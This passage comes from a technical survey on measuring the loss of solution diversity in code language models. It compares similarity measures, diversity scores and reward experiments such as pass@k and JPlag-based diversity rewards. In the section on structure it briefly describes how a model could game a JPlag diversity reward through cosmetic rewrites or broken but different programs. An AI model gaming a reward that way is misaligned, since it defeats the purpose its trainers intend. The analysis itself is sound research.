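Name-blind matching correctly gives the renamed copy a perfect score. But it rates the sorting version as closer to a hash-set version than the two hash-set versions are to each other, partly because `ys = sorted(` and `seen = set(` become identical once the names are removed.

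Output comparison seems able to tell the programs apart if it includes the odd inputs described earlier, because sorting and hashing each fail on one of them. If the task allows such lists, the programs that fail are wrong. If it doesn't, the difference is outside what the task asked for, though it may still matter to someone who uses the code.

Shypula and colleagues avoid the limit by leaving out the specification. They turned 108 contest problems into prompts that give only an input format, an example input and a function signature. One prompt describes a function that takes a list of tuples of four real numbers but doesn't specify what to compute. A program might add the numbers, or treat them as coordinates and calculate a distance. Either is valid as long as it runs without errors and returns something for every test input.

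Two valid programs count as equivalent if their outputs match on every test. The tests may miss an input on which the programs would differ. Shypula and colleagues accept this because it can only lower the measured variety. Their pairwise score counts a valid program and an invalid one as different, so invalid programs can raise it. Because the comparison covers only outputs, two programs that add the same numbers by different methods count as equivalent.

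One way to compare two wrong programs is to look at which tests each one fails. If one program fails 4 of 20 tests and another fails 5, independent failures would overlap on 4 × 5 / 20 = 1 test on average. Nogueira and colleagues subtract this expected overlap from the actual one and divide by the standard deviation. If the two programs share three failures, the result is about 2.5, which suggests a common fault. Hard tests can produce the same pattern without a common fault, so Nogueira and colleagues analyse ordinary tests and edge cases separately. The comparison also doesn't show whether the two programs gave the same wrong answer.

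### Steps taken during execution

Bubble sort and insertion sort return the same list but can reach it by different routes. BehaveSim, Zhang and Lu's own measure, compares the routes. It records the intermediate solutions that each program produces, such as the current order of a partly sorted list. It then aligns the two sequences by dynamic time warping, which matches each state in one sequence to one or more states in the other, always moving forwards, so that the total distance between matched states is as small as possible. For sequences X and Y,

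$$\text{similarity}(X, Y) = 1 - \frac{\text{DTW}(X, Y)}{\min(|X|, |Y|)}$$

where DTW is that smallest total and |X| is the number of states in X. The final score is an average over many inputs and starting points.

Bubble sort takes the list 3, 2, 1 through the states 321, 231, 213 and 123. Selection sort, which swaps the smallest value into first place, goes directly from 321 to 123. In this example, the distance between two states is the share of positions that differ, which is simpler than the edit distance that Zhang and Lu use for ordered lists. The best alignment matches bubble sort's first two states to 321 and its last two to 123, for a total distance of 4/3. Dividing by 2, the length of the shorter sequence, gives 2/3, and subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity of 1/3. An insertion sort that swaps neighbours passes through the same four states as bubble sort, so those two have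 a similarity of 1 on this list, though they can differ on longer lists.

BehaveSim gave 1.00 to all six of Zhang and Lu's pairs that implement the same method in different ways, and an average of 0.46 to the 18 pairs with different methods. Zhang and Lu chose both the measure and the pairs, so the perfect result is weaker evidence than it looks. Recording the values of all variables, instead of only the partial solution, worked less well, as different algorithms still scored 0.77 and 0.78 when two embedding models compared the traces. Zhang and Lu attribute these high scores to irrelevant detail.

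A different order of steps does not always mean a different method, though. Two matrix multiplications with their loops in a different order have a BehaveSim score of 0.32, and Jangra and Muresan doubt that the two are different algorithms. The score also depends on how often the experimenter records a state. When Zhang and Lu recorded states at the longest interval they tried, the average score for different methods rose from 0.46 to 0.74.

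BehaveSim's main restriction is that a program must build its answer in steps that someone can define and record. The method suits sorting, graph search and numerical optimisation. The duplicate finders have no partial answers to record, because each one only returns True or False at the end. Jangra and Muresan did not use BehaveSim for their benchmark because many contest problems also lack partial answers.

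### Language-model judges and method labels

A language model can read two programs in almost any language and judge whether they use the same algorithm. Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025), in *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, ask Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, to explain each program separately and then use its explanations to decide whether the algorithms are the same.

Jangra and Muresan use six proprietary models and a four-point scale. "Identical" programs differ only in style. A recursive and an iterative version of one method count as a "variation". "Distinct" programs take meaningfully different approaches, such as brute force and an optimised search. "Very distinct" programs differ in complexity class or theoretical basis. The prompt also requires the time complexity of each program and a one-sentence justification.

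Judges can make mistakes that are hard to predict. Superficial complexity can lead a judge to pass a faulty program, as described earlier, and it may also make two versions of one method look different. Jangra and Muresan's prompt includes only the first 4,000 characters of each program, so the judge never receives the end of a longer one. On 100 pairs of programs, the rank correlations between their judges ranged from about 0.46 to 0.74. Jangra and Muresan attribute this mainly to judges using different thresholds for similarity, so a count of distinct algorithms depends on the choice of judge.

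Reporting several measures for the same programs makes it easy to spot a conclusion that holds under only one of them. *Is Functional Correctness Enough to Evaluate Code Language Models?* (2024) uses three, including CodeBERT embeddings and a language-model judge.

One method labels each program separately, then compares the labels. Jangra and Muresan's list has 13 paradigms (such as simulation), 64 techniques (such as binary lifting, which jumps ahead in powers of two) and 22 data structures (such as arrays), and a program can have several labels of each kind. Two programs differ strongly if their paradigms differ, moderately if they share a paradigm but not a technique, and weakly if only their data structures differ. Jangra and Muresan tried six language models as labelers and chose Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because its labels agreed best with the others' and it cost the least.

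Labels are easier to interpret than a similarity score of 0.7, but a fixed list of labels can miss differences. Jangra and Muresan selected a pair of human solutions for each of 7,623 problems, using language-model judges to check that the algorithms differed. In 675 of those pairs, or 9%, both programs got the same labels at all three levels. Either the list is too coarse for these pairs or the judges were wrong about them.

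Exact rules can replace the language model when there are only a few tasks. According to Jangra and Muresan, Narula and colleagues (2026) wrote syntax-tree patterns by hand to recognise the families of algorithms for each task. Every task needed its own patterns, so the study covered only 11 tasks.

### How well the measures match a reference

Validating a similarity score requires pairs of programs already known to use the same method or different methods. The usual summary is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen same-method pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-method pair, counting ties as half. A perfect ordering gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

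Comparing each of the two same-method pairs in the table above with each of the three different-method pairs gives six comparisons. Name-blind matching gets four of them right, for an AUC of 0.67. The outputs on integer lists tie every time, for an AUC of 0.5. Two-token overlap gets all six right, for an AUC of 1, but the scores in one comparison are 0.20 and 0.19, and AUC ignores the size of the margin. Five pairs are also far too few to recommend a measure.

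Jangra and Muresan ran two larger checks on contest programs. The first used 100 random pairs. They compared each of six language-model judges with the majority of the other five and found an AUC of about 0.85. An embedding model called CodeXEmbed reached 0.709 and dependency graphs reached 0.657 when compared with the majority of all six judges.

The second check used 700 pairs, including 200 chosen because they had passed an earlier filter and were likely to be harder. CodeXEmbed scored 0.686, the small Llama judge that Lee and colleagues use scored about the same, and dependency graphs scored 0.577. After tuning on 14,195 other pairs labeled by language models, CodeXEmbed scored 0.727. Most of DivAlgo's results use this tuned version. Given one same-method pair and one different-method pair, it still ranks them in the wrong order about 27% of the time. Averaging over many programs reduces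 the effect of random mistakes, but it won't remove a consistent bias toward some kinds of code.

These figures measure agreement with language models, since no person labelled the reference pairs. Judges may agree because they share misconceptions. The three models that labelled the tuning data also voted on the reference labels, so some of the gain from 0.686 to 0.727 may come from learning those models' preferences.

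Zhang and Lu's hand-picked pairs test the embedding without relying on the judges. The tuned embedding gave an average similarity of 0.87 to pairs that use the same method in different code and 0.65 to pairs that use different methods. The untuned version gave 0.97 and 0.89. Tuning widened the gap from 0.08 to 0.22, even though the tuning data was in C++ and these pairs are in Python. But tuning a smaller embedding model, Jina, in the same way narrowed its gap from 0.14 to 0.09.

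Older measures also do well on these pairs. Using the scores Zhang and Lu list for each pair, the AUC for separating the six same-method pairs from the 18 different-method pairs is 0.97 for CodeBLEU, 0.88 for BLEU, 0.87 for syntax trees and 0.86 for the untuned Jina embedding. Zhang and Lu's conclusion that existing measures consistently fail to distinguish how algorithms work is too strong for this contrast.

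It holds better for the six other pairs, which look alike but take different steps. Text and structure measures rate these pairs as nearly identical. Three of them produce different outputs, so at most one program in each could be a correct answer to a fully specified task. The other three differ only in the order of loops or tree branches. Such pairs matter less when the question is whether a model's correct solutions use different methods. Still, 24 short textbook pairs are an easy test, and the low AUC of dependency graphs on contest code suggests structure is a much poorer guide to method in longer programs.

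Human verdicts would be a better reference, but they are hard to get. Jangra and Muresan cite an annotation study by Lee and colleagues that measured human agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.58 for pairs of programs between 100 and 500 edits apart, but only 0.25 for pairs more than 500 edits apart. If two annotators each called half of the pairs different, they would have agreed on 79% of the closer pairs and about 63% of the others. Jangra and Muresan say they used language models instead of people because two C++ solutions in the collection from which they built DivAlgo are at least 1,800 edits apart on average.

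## From pairs of programs to a measure of diversity loss

A similarity score compares only two programs, so it can't by itself measure mode collapse, which concerns all the programs a model writes for a problem. To measure the loss of diversity, researchers combine the pairwise scores into one number per problem, average these numbers over problems, and compare the averages before and after training. Of the several ways to combine the scores, one can give a loss of a third and another a loss of three quarters for the same programs.

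Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem before post-training. Five pass the tests, of which two use method A, two use method B and one uses method C. After post-training, it writes ten more programs. All ten pass, nine using method A and one using method B.

### Scores for a set of programs

Take n programs for one problem, and let d(i, j) be the distance between programs i and j, from 0 (the same) to 1 (nothing in common). The mean pairwise distance is

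$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(i,j)$$

If d is 0 for two programs that use the same method and 1 otherwise, D is the chance that two programs picked at random from the set use different methods. Le Bronnec and colleagues set d to one minus the JPlag similarity, and Karouzos and colleagues set it to the cosine distance between sentence embeddings.

Other scores first sort the programs into groups. Method labels supply the groups directly, but a similarity score needs a threshold. Le Bronnec and colleagues link any two programs whose JPlag similarity exceeds 0.7 and treat each connected set as a cluster. Two programs with little in common can therefore share a cluster, for example because both link to a third.

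A plain count of clusters gives a cluster of one program the same weight as a cluster of ninety. Entropy takes the sizes into account. With p_r as the share of programs in cluster r,

$$H = -\sum_r p_r \log p_r, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H}$$

The exponential turns the entropy into an effective number of clusters. Four equally common clusters give exactly 4, and four unequal ones give less.

The Vendi score needs no threshold. It starts from an n × n matrix of pairwise similarities with ones on the diagonal, divides the matrix by n, and applies the same formula to its eigenvalues λ:

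$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

If every similarity is 0 or 1 and the programs fall into distinct clusters, the non-zero eigenvalues are the cluster shares, so the Vendi score equals the effective number of clusters. Intermediate similarities make the score harder to interpret. Under Jangra and Muresan's tuned embedding, similarity averages 0.87 between programs that use the same method and 0.65 between programs that use different methods. Ten programs that share one method score 1.9 if every pair is at 0.87, while ten programs with ten different methods score only 3.7 if every pair is at 0.65. The score also grows with set size. If every pair is at 0.87, five programs score 1.6 and fifty score 2.4. Vendi scores therefore don't count algorithms, and they are comparable only between sets of equal size under the same embedding.

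A Vendi score adds little evidence to a mean distance computed from the same embedding. Karouzos and colleagues report both and note that the two measures should be expected to agree.

Coverage measures whether a model reaches methods that people are known to use. Jangra and Muresan take two human solutions to each problem, here X and Y, and compute

$$\text{coverage}(S) = \max_{s \in S} M_X(s) \cdot \max_{s \in S} M_Y(s)$$

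where M_X(s) is 1 if program s shares a method label with X, and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 only if the set S includes a match for each human solution. One shared label is enough for a match, so they restrict the measure to 484 problems on which the labels of X and Y don't overlap at the level they compare. A third method earns nothing. When they scored sets of other human solutions in the same way, coverage averaged between 55% and 80%, which suggests that many of these problems have more than two solutions worth counting.

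Shypula and colleagues define effective semantic diversity as the number of distinct behaviours among the valid programs, divided by K, the number of programs drawn. Programs that crash count towards K but not towards the behaviours. With V valid programs,

$$\frac{\text{distinct}}{K} = \frac{V}{K} \times \frac{\text{distinct}}{V}$$

The first factor is reliability and the second is variety per valid program, so the score can rise while variety falls. A model with two valid programs out of ten, each with its own behaviour, scores 0.2. If training makes all ten valid but leaves only four behaviours, the score doubles to 0.4, even though variety per valid program has fallen from 1 to 0.4. The score suits someone who wants as many different working programs as possible from a fixed budget, but studies of mode collapse need to report the two factors separately.

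### The example under each score

The table applies the scores to the programs that pass. The effective semantic diversity row counts methods instead of behaviours.

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct methods | 3 | 2 |
| Effective number of methods | 2.87 | 1.38 |
| Mean pairwise difference | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Expected distinct methods in five passing programs | 3 | 1.5 |
| Coverage, if the human solutions use A and B | 1 | 1 |
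| Coverage, if the human solutions use A and C | 1 | 0 |
| Distinct methods per program drawn | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Before training, the five passing programs form ten pairs, and eight of them combine different methods. After training, ten passing programs form 45 pairs, and only the nine that include the B program combine different methods. The entropy of the methods falls from 1.055 to 0.325, and its exponential falls from 2.87 to 1.38.

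The count of methods falls by 33%, the effective number by 52% and the mean pairwise difference by 75%. These percentages differ because the scores weight rare methods differently. If a model wrote 98 programs with method A, one with B and one with C, the count would still be 3, but the effective number would be 1.12 and the mean pairwise difference 0.04. A user who takes one or two programs will notice the loss that the pairwise score measures, while the count matters more to someone who draws hundreds and searches through them.

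If the last row used behaviours, as Shypula and colleagues do, it would show 0.1 in both columns, since all correct programs for a fully specified task behave alike. Invalid programs can also inflate their pairwise score. Five identical valid programs and five broken ones score 25/45, or 0.56, the same as ten valid programs split evenly between two behaviours. Shypula and colleagues use the pairwise version to compare valid programs with each other, so broken programs cannot inflate the score there.

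### Unequal numbers of correct programs

Post-training usually raises the pass rate, so the trained model contributes more correct programs to the comparison and has more chances to include a rare method. In the example, its ten passing programs use two methods. A fair comparison with the earlier model's five passing programs would use the number of methods expected in a random five of those ten.

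There is an exact formula. If m programs pass and m_j of them use method j, the expected number of distinct methods in a random subset of k is

$$S_k = \sum_j \left[ 1 - \frac{\binom{m-m_j}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \right]$$

Each term is the pass@k estimator with "uses method j" in place of "passes the tests". Ecologists use the same formula to compare species counts from samples of different sizes. After training, every subset of five includes method A and half include B, so the average is 1.5 methods per subset.

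Set size affects the other scores unequally. Over subsets of five, the effective number averages 1.32 instead of 1.38, while the mean pairwise difference stays at exactly 0.20. Dividing the number of methods by the number of programs gives a score that is even more sensitive to set size, because the number of methods soon stops growing as programs are added. Three methods score 0.6 in a set of five programs but only 0.06 in a set of fifty. Shypula and colleagues saw their own score fall this way and switched to the pairwise version when they compared sets of different sizes.

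Subsampling discards whole problems as well as programs. In one comparison of a model with people, Jangra and Muresan required 25 correct solutions from each, and only 412 of their 1,000 test problems qualified. This requirement tends to remove hard problems. The theory predicts that pass/fail training narrows solutions most on problems the model solves only some of the time, so equal-size comparisons may leave out many of the problems with the largest losses of diversity.

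### Removed errors and narrowing

Karouzos and colleagues separate the loss of errors from the loss of alternatives by computing the mean distance twice. D_a covers all the samples for a problem, and D_c covers only the correct ones, of which there must be at least two. The change between two models then splits exactly:

$$\Delta D_a = \Delta D_c + \Delta (D_a - D_c)$$

The first term is the change in variety among correct programs. The second is the change in whatever the errors add.

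Suppose that each of the five broken programs in the example differs from every other program. Before training, 43 of the 45 pairs differ, so D_a is 0.96. After training there are no errors, and D_a and D_c are both 0.20. D_a has fallen by 0.76. Narrowing accounts for 0.60 of that, or 79%, and the removal of errors accounts for the other 0.16. In the results of Karouzos and colleagues, narrowing's share of the loss ranges from under 10% on HumanEval to 83% on a test of following formatting instructions.

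If the five broken programs all contain the same mistake and count as one extra method, only 33 pairs differ, so D_a starts at 0.73 and falls by 0.53. The narrowing among correct programs is still 0.60, which is 112.5% of the total fall. The share exceeds 100% because the errors were more alike than the correct programs, so removing them raised the average distance.

The correct programs are identical in both versions, and only the errors differ. A small narrowing share can therefore mean that the correct programs stayed varied or that the earlier model failed in many different ways. D_c before and after post-training should be the main result, with the percentage as a supplement.

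Averaging D_c over each model's own solved problems can compare models on different problems. A weak base model may produce two correct programs only for the easier problems, while its successor does so for nearly all of them. D_c also depends on how the distance between programs is measured. Karouzos and colleagues compute the split with a sentence embedding model, which may be poorly suited to comparing programs. For code, they add an embedding trained on code and a comparison of syntax trees, both applied to correct programs.

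### Why pass@k is only an indirect sign of variety

Pass@k depends only on how often a model solves each problem, so two models with the same success rates have the same pass@k for every k, even if one writes near-copies and the other writes substantially different programs. In the example, pass@5 rises from 0.996 to 1 while the expected number of distinct methods in five correct programs halves.

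Le Bronnec and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, with several rewards. Two of the resulting models had nearly the same pass@100, 99.0% and 99.2%, but the effective number of JPlag clusters among their correct programs averaged about 12 per problem for one and 81 for the other.

Pass@k does reflect whether attempts at the same problem have different outcomes. If one model solves each problem in half its attempts, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 0.5. Pass@10 is 0.999 for the first and still 0.5 for the second. A pass@k that hardly grows with k therefore shows that failures repeat, but not that successes do.

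A released model can have a higher pass@16 than another but less variety among its correct answers. On HumanEval, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 beats the version that answers directly at pass@1 (87.7% to 81.2%) but trails it at pass@16 (95.7% to 98.2%). Karouzos and colleagues attribute the reversal to samples that repeat the same solution. Yet across their six tasks with checkable answers, they find that the reasoning version keeps more variety among its correct answers than the direct one.

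There is still some reason to expect a connection, because a model that also tries other methods may still solve a hard problem when the usual method fails. But a model that always uses the same method and makes a careless mistake in half its attempts gains just as much from extra samples.

### Other differences that can look like collapse

Temperature can affect diversity as much as training does. Le Bronnec and colleagues raised the temperature from 1 to 2 for a model trained with a pass/fail reward, and its JPlag diversity rose from 0.297 to 0.417. This 0.12 increase is more than twice the average decrease of 0.046 that they measured from pass/fail training across all their models and benchmarks.

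The usual remedy is to sample every model at the same temperature, but the measured loss still depends on which temperature is used. Suppose a base model chooses evenly between two methods with a single token, and its trained version chooses them 90% and 10% of the time. At T = 1, two programs from the base model use different methods 50% of the time, compared with 18% for two programs from the trained model, a loss of 64%. At T = 0.6, the base model stays at 50% but the trained model falls to 5%, so the loss grows to 90%. Karouzos and colleagues sample every checkpoint at 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0.

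Tuning the temperature for each model addresses the more practical question of how much variety users lose at the settings they would choose, but it mixes the effect of training with the effect of tuning. Sweeping over several temperatures avoids the choice. Shypula and colleagues plot validity and diversity at each setting, and their effective score drops when the temperature is too low, because programs repeat, and when it is too high, because more programs are broken.

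Prompts cause similar trouble because base models don't reliably follow instructions. Shypula and colleagues used three prompt formats: the task alone, the task after two worked examples, and the task after two examples with reasoning. In their story-writing experiment, the base Llama 3.1 8B had an effective diversity of 6.3% with two examples and 11.8% when the examples included reasoning. Tulu 3, a post-trained version of the same model, scored 19.1% and 18.5% in those formats. Its score was therefore three times the base model's with plain examples, but only 1.6 times when the examples included reasoning.

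Changing the format while keeping the weights is one way to separate the format's effect from the model's. Karouzos and colleagues did this by making the reasoning versions of Olmo 3 answer without reasoning first. They report that variety did not recover, but their own variety scores for the final model rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4 on three summarisation tasks. On one of those tasks they also report a large drop in quality, so some of the extra variety may come from bad summaries, which no test suite can filter out of prose.

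Longer answers contain more distinct word sequences by chance, and the explanations or comments around a program can vary while the program stays the same. Karouzos and colleagues therefore divide the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected from random tokens, and they remove reasoning before scoring. Le Bronnec and colleagues extract the code from each answer, remove comments before measuring token overlap, and check that answer length and code length are each similar across training methods.

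A benchmark can also leak into the training data. A model that has memorised a published solution will repeat it, which raises accuracy and lowers variety in the same way as mode collapse. Karouzos and colleagues checked for leaks by searching Olmo 3's post-training data for runs of 13 tokens that also occur in the test problems. Nine of their 15 tasks had an overlap of at most 2%, but HumanEval was among the six with 7% to 30%. The search cannot detect a reworded problem, and it did not cover the pretraining data.

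Finally, problems with only one sensible method pull every model's average towards zero and make real losses elsewhere look small. Jangra and Muresan avoid most of them by starting from contest problems with at least 20 correct C++ submissions and keeping only those with a pair of human solutions that their judges called different. This makes losses easier to detect, but it selects problems that people are known to solve in different ways, so the gap between models and people is probably larger there than on everyday code.

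### A protocol for measuring the loss

No single study discussed so far controls for all of this, but their methods combine into a workable design.

1. Use checkpoints from every stage of one model's training: the base model, then the models after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

2. Choose problems with at least two known methods, preferably published after the training data was collected. Run every reference solution against the tests, including the time limit. Add some problems with only one method as a check, since the algorithmic measure should hardly change on them.

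3. Give all checkpoints the same prompts and sampling settings, then repeat the comparison with a second prompt format and at several temperatures. Draw enough programs to get about 50 correct ones per problem. A method with a 5% share is missing from 44% of sets of 16, but from only 8% of sets of 50.

4. Compare equal numbers of correct programs, on problems where every checkpoint reaches that number. Report how many problems this removes and how hard they were. Give D_a and D_c as well, so that readers can tell removed errors from narrowing.

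5. Use one structural measure, such as JPlag or syntax trees, and one algorithmic measure, such as method labels with a sample checked by hand. If the structural measure falls and the algorithmic one doesn't, the model has standardised how it writes its methods without losing any. For each measure, report both the number of methods or clusters and the mean pairwise difference.

6. Score an equal number of human solutions to the same problems in the same language, since programmers converge on common methods too.

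7. Compute confidence intervals over problems. Sixteen programs form 120 pairs, but those pairs are not 120 independent observations. Le Bronnec and colleagues use a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of problems with replacement and recalculates the difference between two models. If the change in mean pairwise difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 across problems, HumanEval's 164 problems give a 95% interval of about ±0.046, too wide to detect a change as small as the average one they found for pass/fail training.

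8. Repeat the training if possible, because an interval over problems ignores the luck of a single run. Le Bronnec and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen3 model five times with a reward based on pass@k, and its JPlag diversity on MBPP averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.065. The single run in their main comparison scored 0.39. Developers usually release only one run of each model, so studies of released models cannot measure this variation.

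9. Have the same checkpoints write stories, and compare the variety of all their samples. Percentage losses for stories and programs are not on a common scale, so a 60% loss in one and a 50% loss in the other would not show which narrowed more. The stories serve as a check on the model. If they narrow while the correct programs stay varied, code has resisted a collapse that happened elsewhere. If neither narrows, the training may simply not have caused mode collapse, and the result says little about whether code is special.

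## Experiments that train one model under different rewards

The most direct test of whether a reward narrows a model's programs is to start several training runs from the same checkpoint and change only the reward. Le Bronnec and colleagues did this with three models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B) and three sets of Python problems. MBPP has short beginner exercises, while Code-Contest and TACO-Cobalt have programming-contest problems. They trained each model on each set under four rewards, then sampled 200 programs for every test problem.

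### One point for each correct program

The simplest of the four rewards gives each program a point if it passes the tests, regardless of how the other programs in its group perform. The paper calls a model trained this way Base-RLVR, a name that is easy to misread as meaning the model before this training.

Three models and 915 test problems give 2,745 before-and-after comparisons. JPlag diversity, which is one minus the average JPlag similarity, fell in 57.2% of them and rose in 36.1%, with a mean change of −0.046. Weighted by the number of problems, the trained models' scores average about 0.39, which implies a starting average of about 0.43. Training therefore tended to make the code more repetitive, but the loss of about a tenth is well short of total collapse. Pass@1 rose by 9.5 percentage points on average.

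The measured loss may also be only the last part of a larger one. Le Bronnec and colleagues call their starting checkpoints base models but don't say whether they had already been post-trained. The Qwen models' names suggest that they had, since they lack the "Base" that Qwen adds to the names of its pretrained-only versions, as in Qwen3-4B-Base. If so, any variety that supervised fine-tuning removed was gone before the first measurement, and the experiment shows only the effect of further reinforcement learning.

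The 57.2% also covers all samples, including broken programs. After correctness-only training on TACO-Cobalt, Qwen3-4B has a JPlag diversity of 0.357 over all its programs but 0.274 over the correct ones. Including broken programs therefore raises diversity by 0.083, more than the average fall of 0.046, so fewer errors alone could explain a fall of that size, without any loss of correct alternatives. Le Bronnec and colleagues report correct-only diversity for the trained models but not for the starting checkpoints, so nobody can tell how much of the loss comes from removed errors and how much from narrowing.

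### One point for the whole group

A pass@k reward gives a group of k programs one point if at least one of them passes. To share out the credit, a rule from Tang and colleagues (2025) removes each program in turn and checks whether the group would still have succeeded. With r = 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, program i receives

$$A_i = \max_j r_j - \max_{j \neq i} r_j$$

In a group of ten programs, every program gets zero if all ten fail. If exactly one passes, it gets 1 and the others get zero, because the group would fail without it. If two or more pass, every program gets zero, because the group would still succeed if any one of them were removed. Le Bronnec and colleagues used a centred variant of this rule, with k = 10.

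They also tested PKPO, a method by Walder and Karkhanis (2026) that draws more programs (32 in these experiments) and averages the same credit over every subset of ten. In its basic form, a program that is the only one of 32 to pass gets 0.31. If five pass, each of them gets 0.07, and if 16 pass, each gets 0.0002. If 24 or more pass, every subset of ten contains at least two correct programs, so the credit is zero.

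It is tempting to conclude that these rules favour unusual solutions, but neither of them compares one program with another. If J is the probability that one sample passes, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − J)^k, and its gradient is

$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-J)^{k-1}\,\nabla J$$

For a single problem, the gradient of the pass@k reward is the gradient of the correctness-only reward multiplied by a number. With k = 10, that number is 3.9 when J is 0.1, about 0.02 when J is 0.5, and almost zero when J is 0.9. In the idealised duplicate-checking example, where half the programs pass at the start, a pass@10 reward would push the model in the same direction as the correctness-only reward, but only 2% as hard. Hash sets would gain little on nested loops because training would change little. If training continued until errors fell to 1%, it would end with the same 88% hash sets.

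Alternatives can gain more when a model trains on many problems. Suppose one problem allows lists of lists as input. Python cannot hash lists, so every program that uses a hash set fails. One program with nested loops passes and gets all the credit. Correctness-only training also rewards that program, but it keeps rewarding hash sets on the easier problems, where a pass@k reward has nearly stopped doing so. Because the same parameters produce every program, the pass@k reward may then make nested loops more likely on other problems too. Le Bronnec and colleagues did not test this explanation.

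The table gives their results for all four rewards, each compared with the starting checkpoint. The last reward adds a penalty for similar programs.

| Reward | Mean change in pass@1 (points) | Mean change in pass@100 (points) | JPlag diversity rose | JPlag diversity fell | Mean change in JPlag diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +9.5 | +10.6 | 36.1% | 57.2% | −0.046 |
| Pass@k, one group | +4.5 | +12.4 | 66.9% | 32.4% | +0.123 |
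| Pass@k, averaged over subsets (PKPO) | +7.2 | +15.5 | 60.0% | 38.9% | +0.083 |
| Correctness plus JPlag diversity | +16.4 | +17.3 | 77.4% | 22.6% | +0.298 |

Both pass@k rewards raised diversity but improved pass@1 less than the correctness-only reward did. On TACO-Cobalt, Qwen3-8B reached a pass@1 of 15.8% with the one-group pass@k reward and 29.2% with the correctness-only reward.

Among correct programs alone, the one-group version still scored higher on diversity than correctness-only training for all nine combinations of model and benchmark, and PKPO did for eight, so extra errors do not explain all of the added diversity. On MBPP, however, both pass@k rewards left every model with fewer effective JPlag clusters of correct programs than correctness-only training did. For Qwen3-8B, the one-group version had 10.9 effective clusters against 17.4 for correctness-only training, although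 its average pairwise diversity was much higher (0.477 against 0.275). Whether a pass@k reward preserves more implementations on easy exercises therefore depends on the diversity measure.

PKPO gives better evidence about the reward's effect than the one-group version does. The one-group version used 10 programs per problem during training, while the others used 32, so both its group size and its reward changed. PKPO kept the group size at 32, and diversity still rose on average.

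A model that always passes maximizes both the correctness-only and pass@k rewards, and neither rewards variety. The runs started from the same checkpoints, so their differences must come from how each reward distributes credit during training. This fits the theoretical argument that the updates, and not only the optimum, determine which solution methods the model keeps.

### A penalty for near-copies

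Le Bronnec and colleagues then changed the reward to the group's number of correct programs plus a weight λ times the group's JPlag diversity. Each program's share of the diversity term is the group's diversity with that program minus its diversity without it.

For example, a group might contain three identical hash-set programs and one sorting program, with zero similarity between the two kinds. Three of the six pairs differ, so the diversity is 0.5. Removing the sorting program would lower the diversity to 0, so that program gets a bonus of 0.5. Removing one hash-set program would raise it to 0.67, so each hash-set program gets −0.17. A broken program can get the same bonus by being different, so training still needs the reward for correctness.

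The gains were largest on MBPP, where Qwen3-8B reached a pass@1 of 90.0% with the penalty, compared with 79.1% under correctness-only training. Its JPlag diversity was 0.927 with the penalty and 0.305 without it. Gains were smaller on contest problems. Qwen3-8B's pass@1 rose from 17.4% to 20.3% on Code-Contest and from 29.2% to 30.3% on TACO-Cobalt, while Olmo3-7B did slightly worse on both than under correctness-only training. MBPP supplies 1,500 of the 2,745 comparisons, so it strongly influences the averages in the table.

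Le Bronnec and colleagues also gave the penalty an extra round of tuning. They chose the learning rate and other shared settings using correctness-only training, then tried four or five values of λ on each dataset and kept the one with the best validation pass@10.

Several controls test simpler explanations for the gains:

- **Temperature.** Sampling the correctness-only Qwen3-4B at temperature 2 instead of 1 raised its pass@100 on MBPP from 90.0% to 92.4%. The model trained with the penalty reached 99.3% at temperature 1, with almost twice the JPlag diversity of the hotter samples.
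- **Length.** The similar lengths of answers and code under all the rewards make padding an unlikely explanation.
- **Repeated training.** Over five runs of Qwen3-4B on MBPP, JPlag diversity averaged 0.306 with correctness only and 0.769 with the penalty, with standard deviations of 0.024 and 0.049. Pass@1 averaged 72.3% and 89.8%. On TACO-Cobalt the pass@1 averages were too close to separate (25.2% and 26.5%), but pass@10 rose from 40.8% to 46.7%.
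- **Diversity without correctness.** When Le Bronnec and colleagues removed the correctness reward, JPlag diversity rose quickly and the programs stopped working.

They also tried other diversity rewards in shorter experiments with Qwen3-4B on MBPP. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens, left JPlag diversity almost unchanged (0.302 against 0.301). A reward based on the Vendi score did not raise even the Vendi score. But a reward for using different individual tokens raised pass@1 from 75.1% to 86.5%. The JPlag reward reached 93.2%, but all its figures in this comparison match those from the main experiment, so the model trained with it may have had more training than the others.

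### Different structure with the same algorithm

A model can lower its JPlag similarity score without changing its algorithm, for example by inserting harmless statements that break up long matches or by rewriting code more compactly. Among the duplicate finders, a simplified JPlag rated the two hash-set versions as less similar to each other than the nested-loop version was to the sorting version. A reward based on that score would therefore be higher for condensing a hash-set version into one line than for replacing nested loops with sorting.

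The scores on MBPP suggest that some of this happened. Qwen3-8B's correct programs formed an effective 81 clusters per problem, but a typical beginner's exercise is very unlikely to have close to 81 algorithms. An increase of 0.6 in JPlag diversity therefore cannot mean that the model learned a proportionate number of new methods.

There is also evidence of real alternatives. Le Bronnec and colleagues show programs from three clusters for the problem of deciding whether some of a set's numbers add up to a target. One builds the set of reachable sums, another fills in a table of true and false values, and the third searches recursively. A single chosen problem can't show how common such differences are. The penalty also raised Qwen3-8B's pass@100 on TACO-Cobalt from 58.5% to 68.7%, which cosmetic rewriting alone would not do.

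### Rewards for formal specifications

Dafny is a programming language with a verifier that can prove whether code meets its specification. A specification includes preconditions, which state which inputs the code accepts, and postconditions, which state what must be true of its output. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to add specifications to existing Dafny programs. They started from pretrained Qwen2.5 models, fine-tuned them on 3,000 examples and then used reinforcement learning. Because the code is given, the models' outputs vary only in their specifications.

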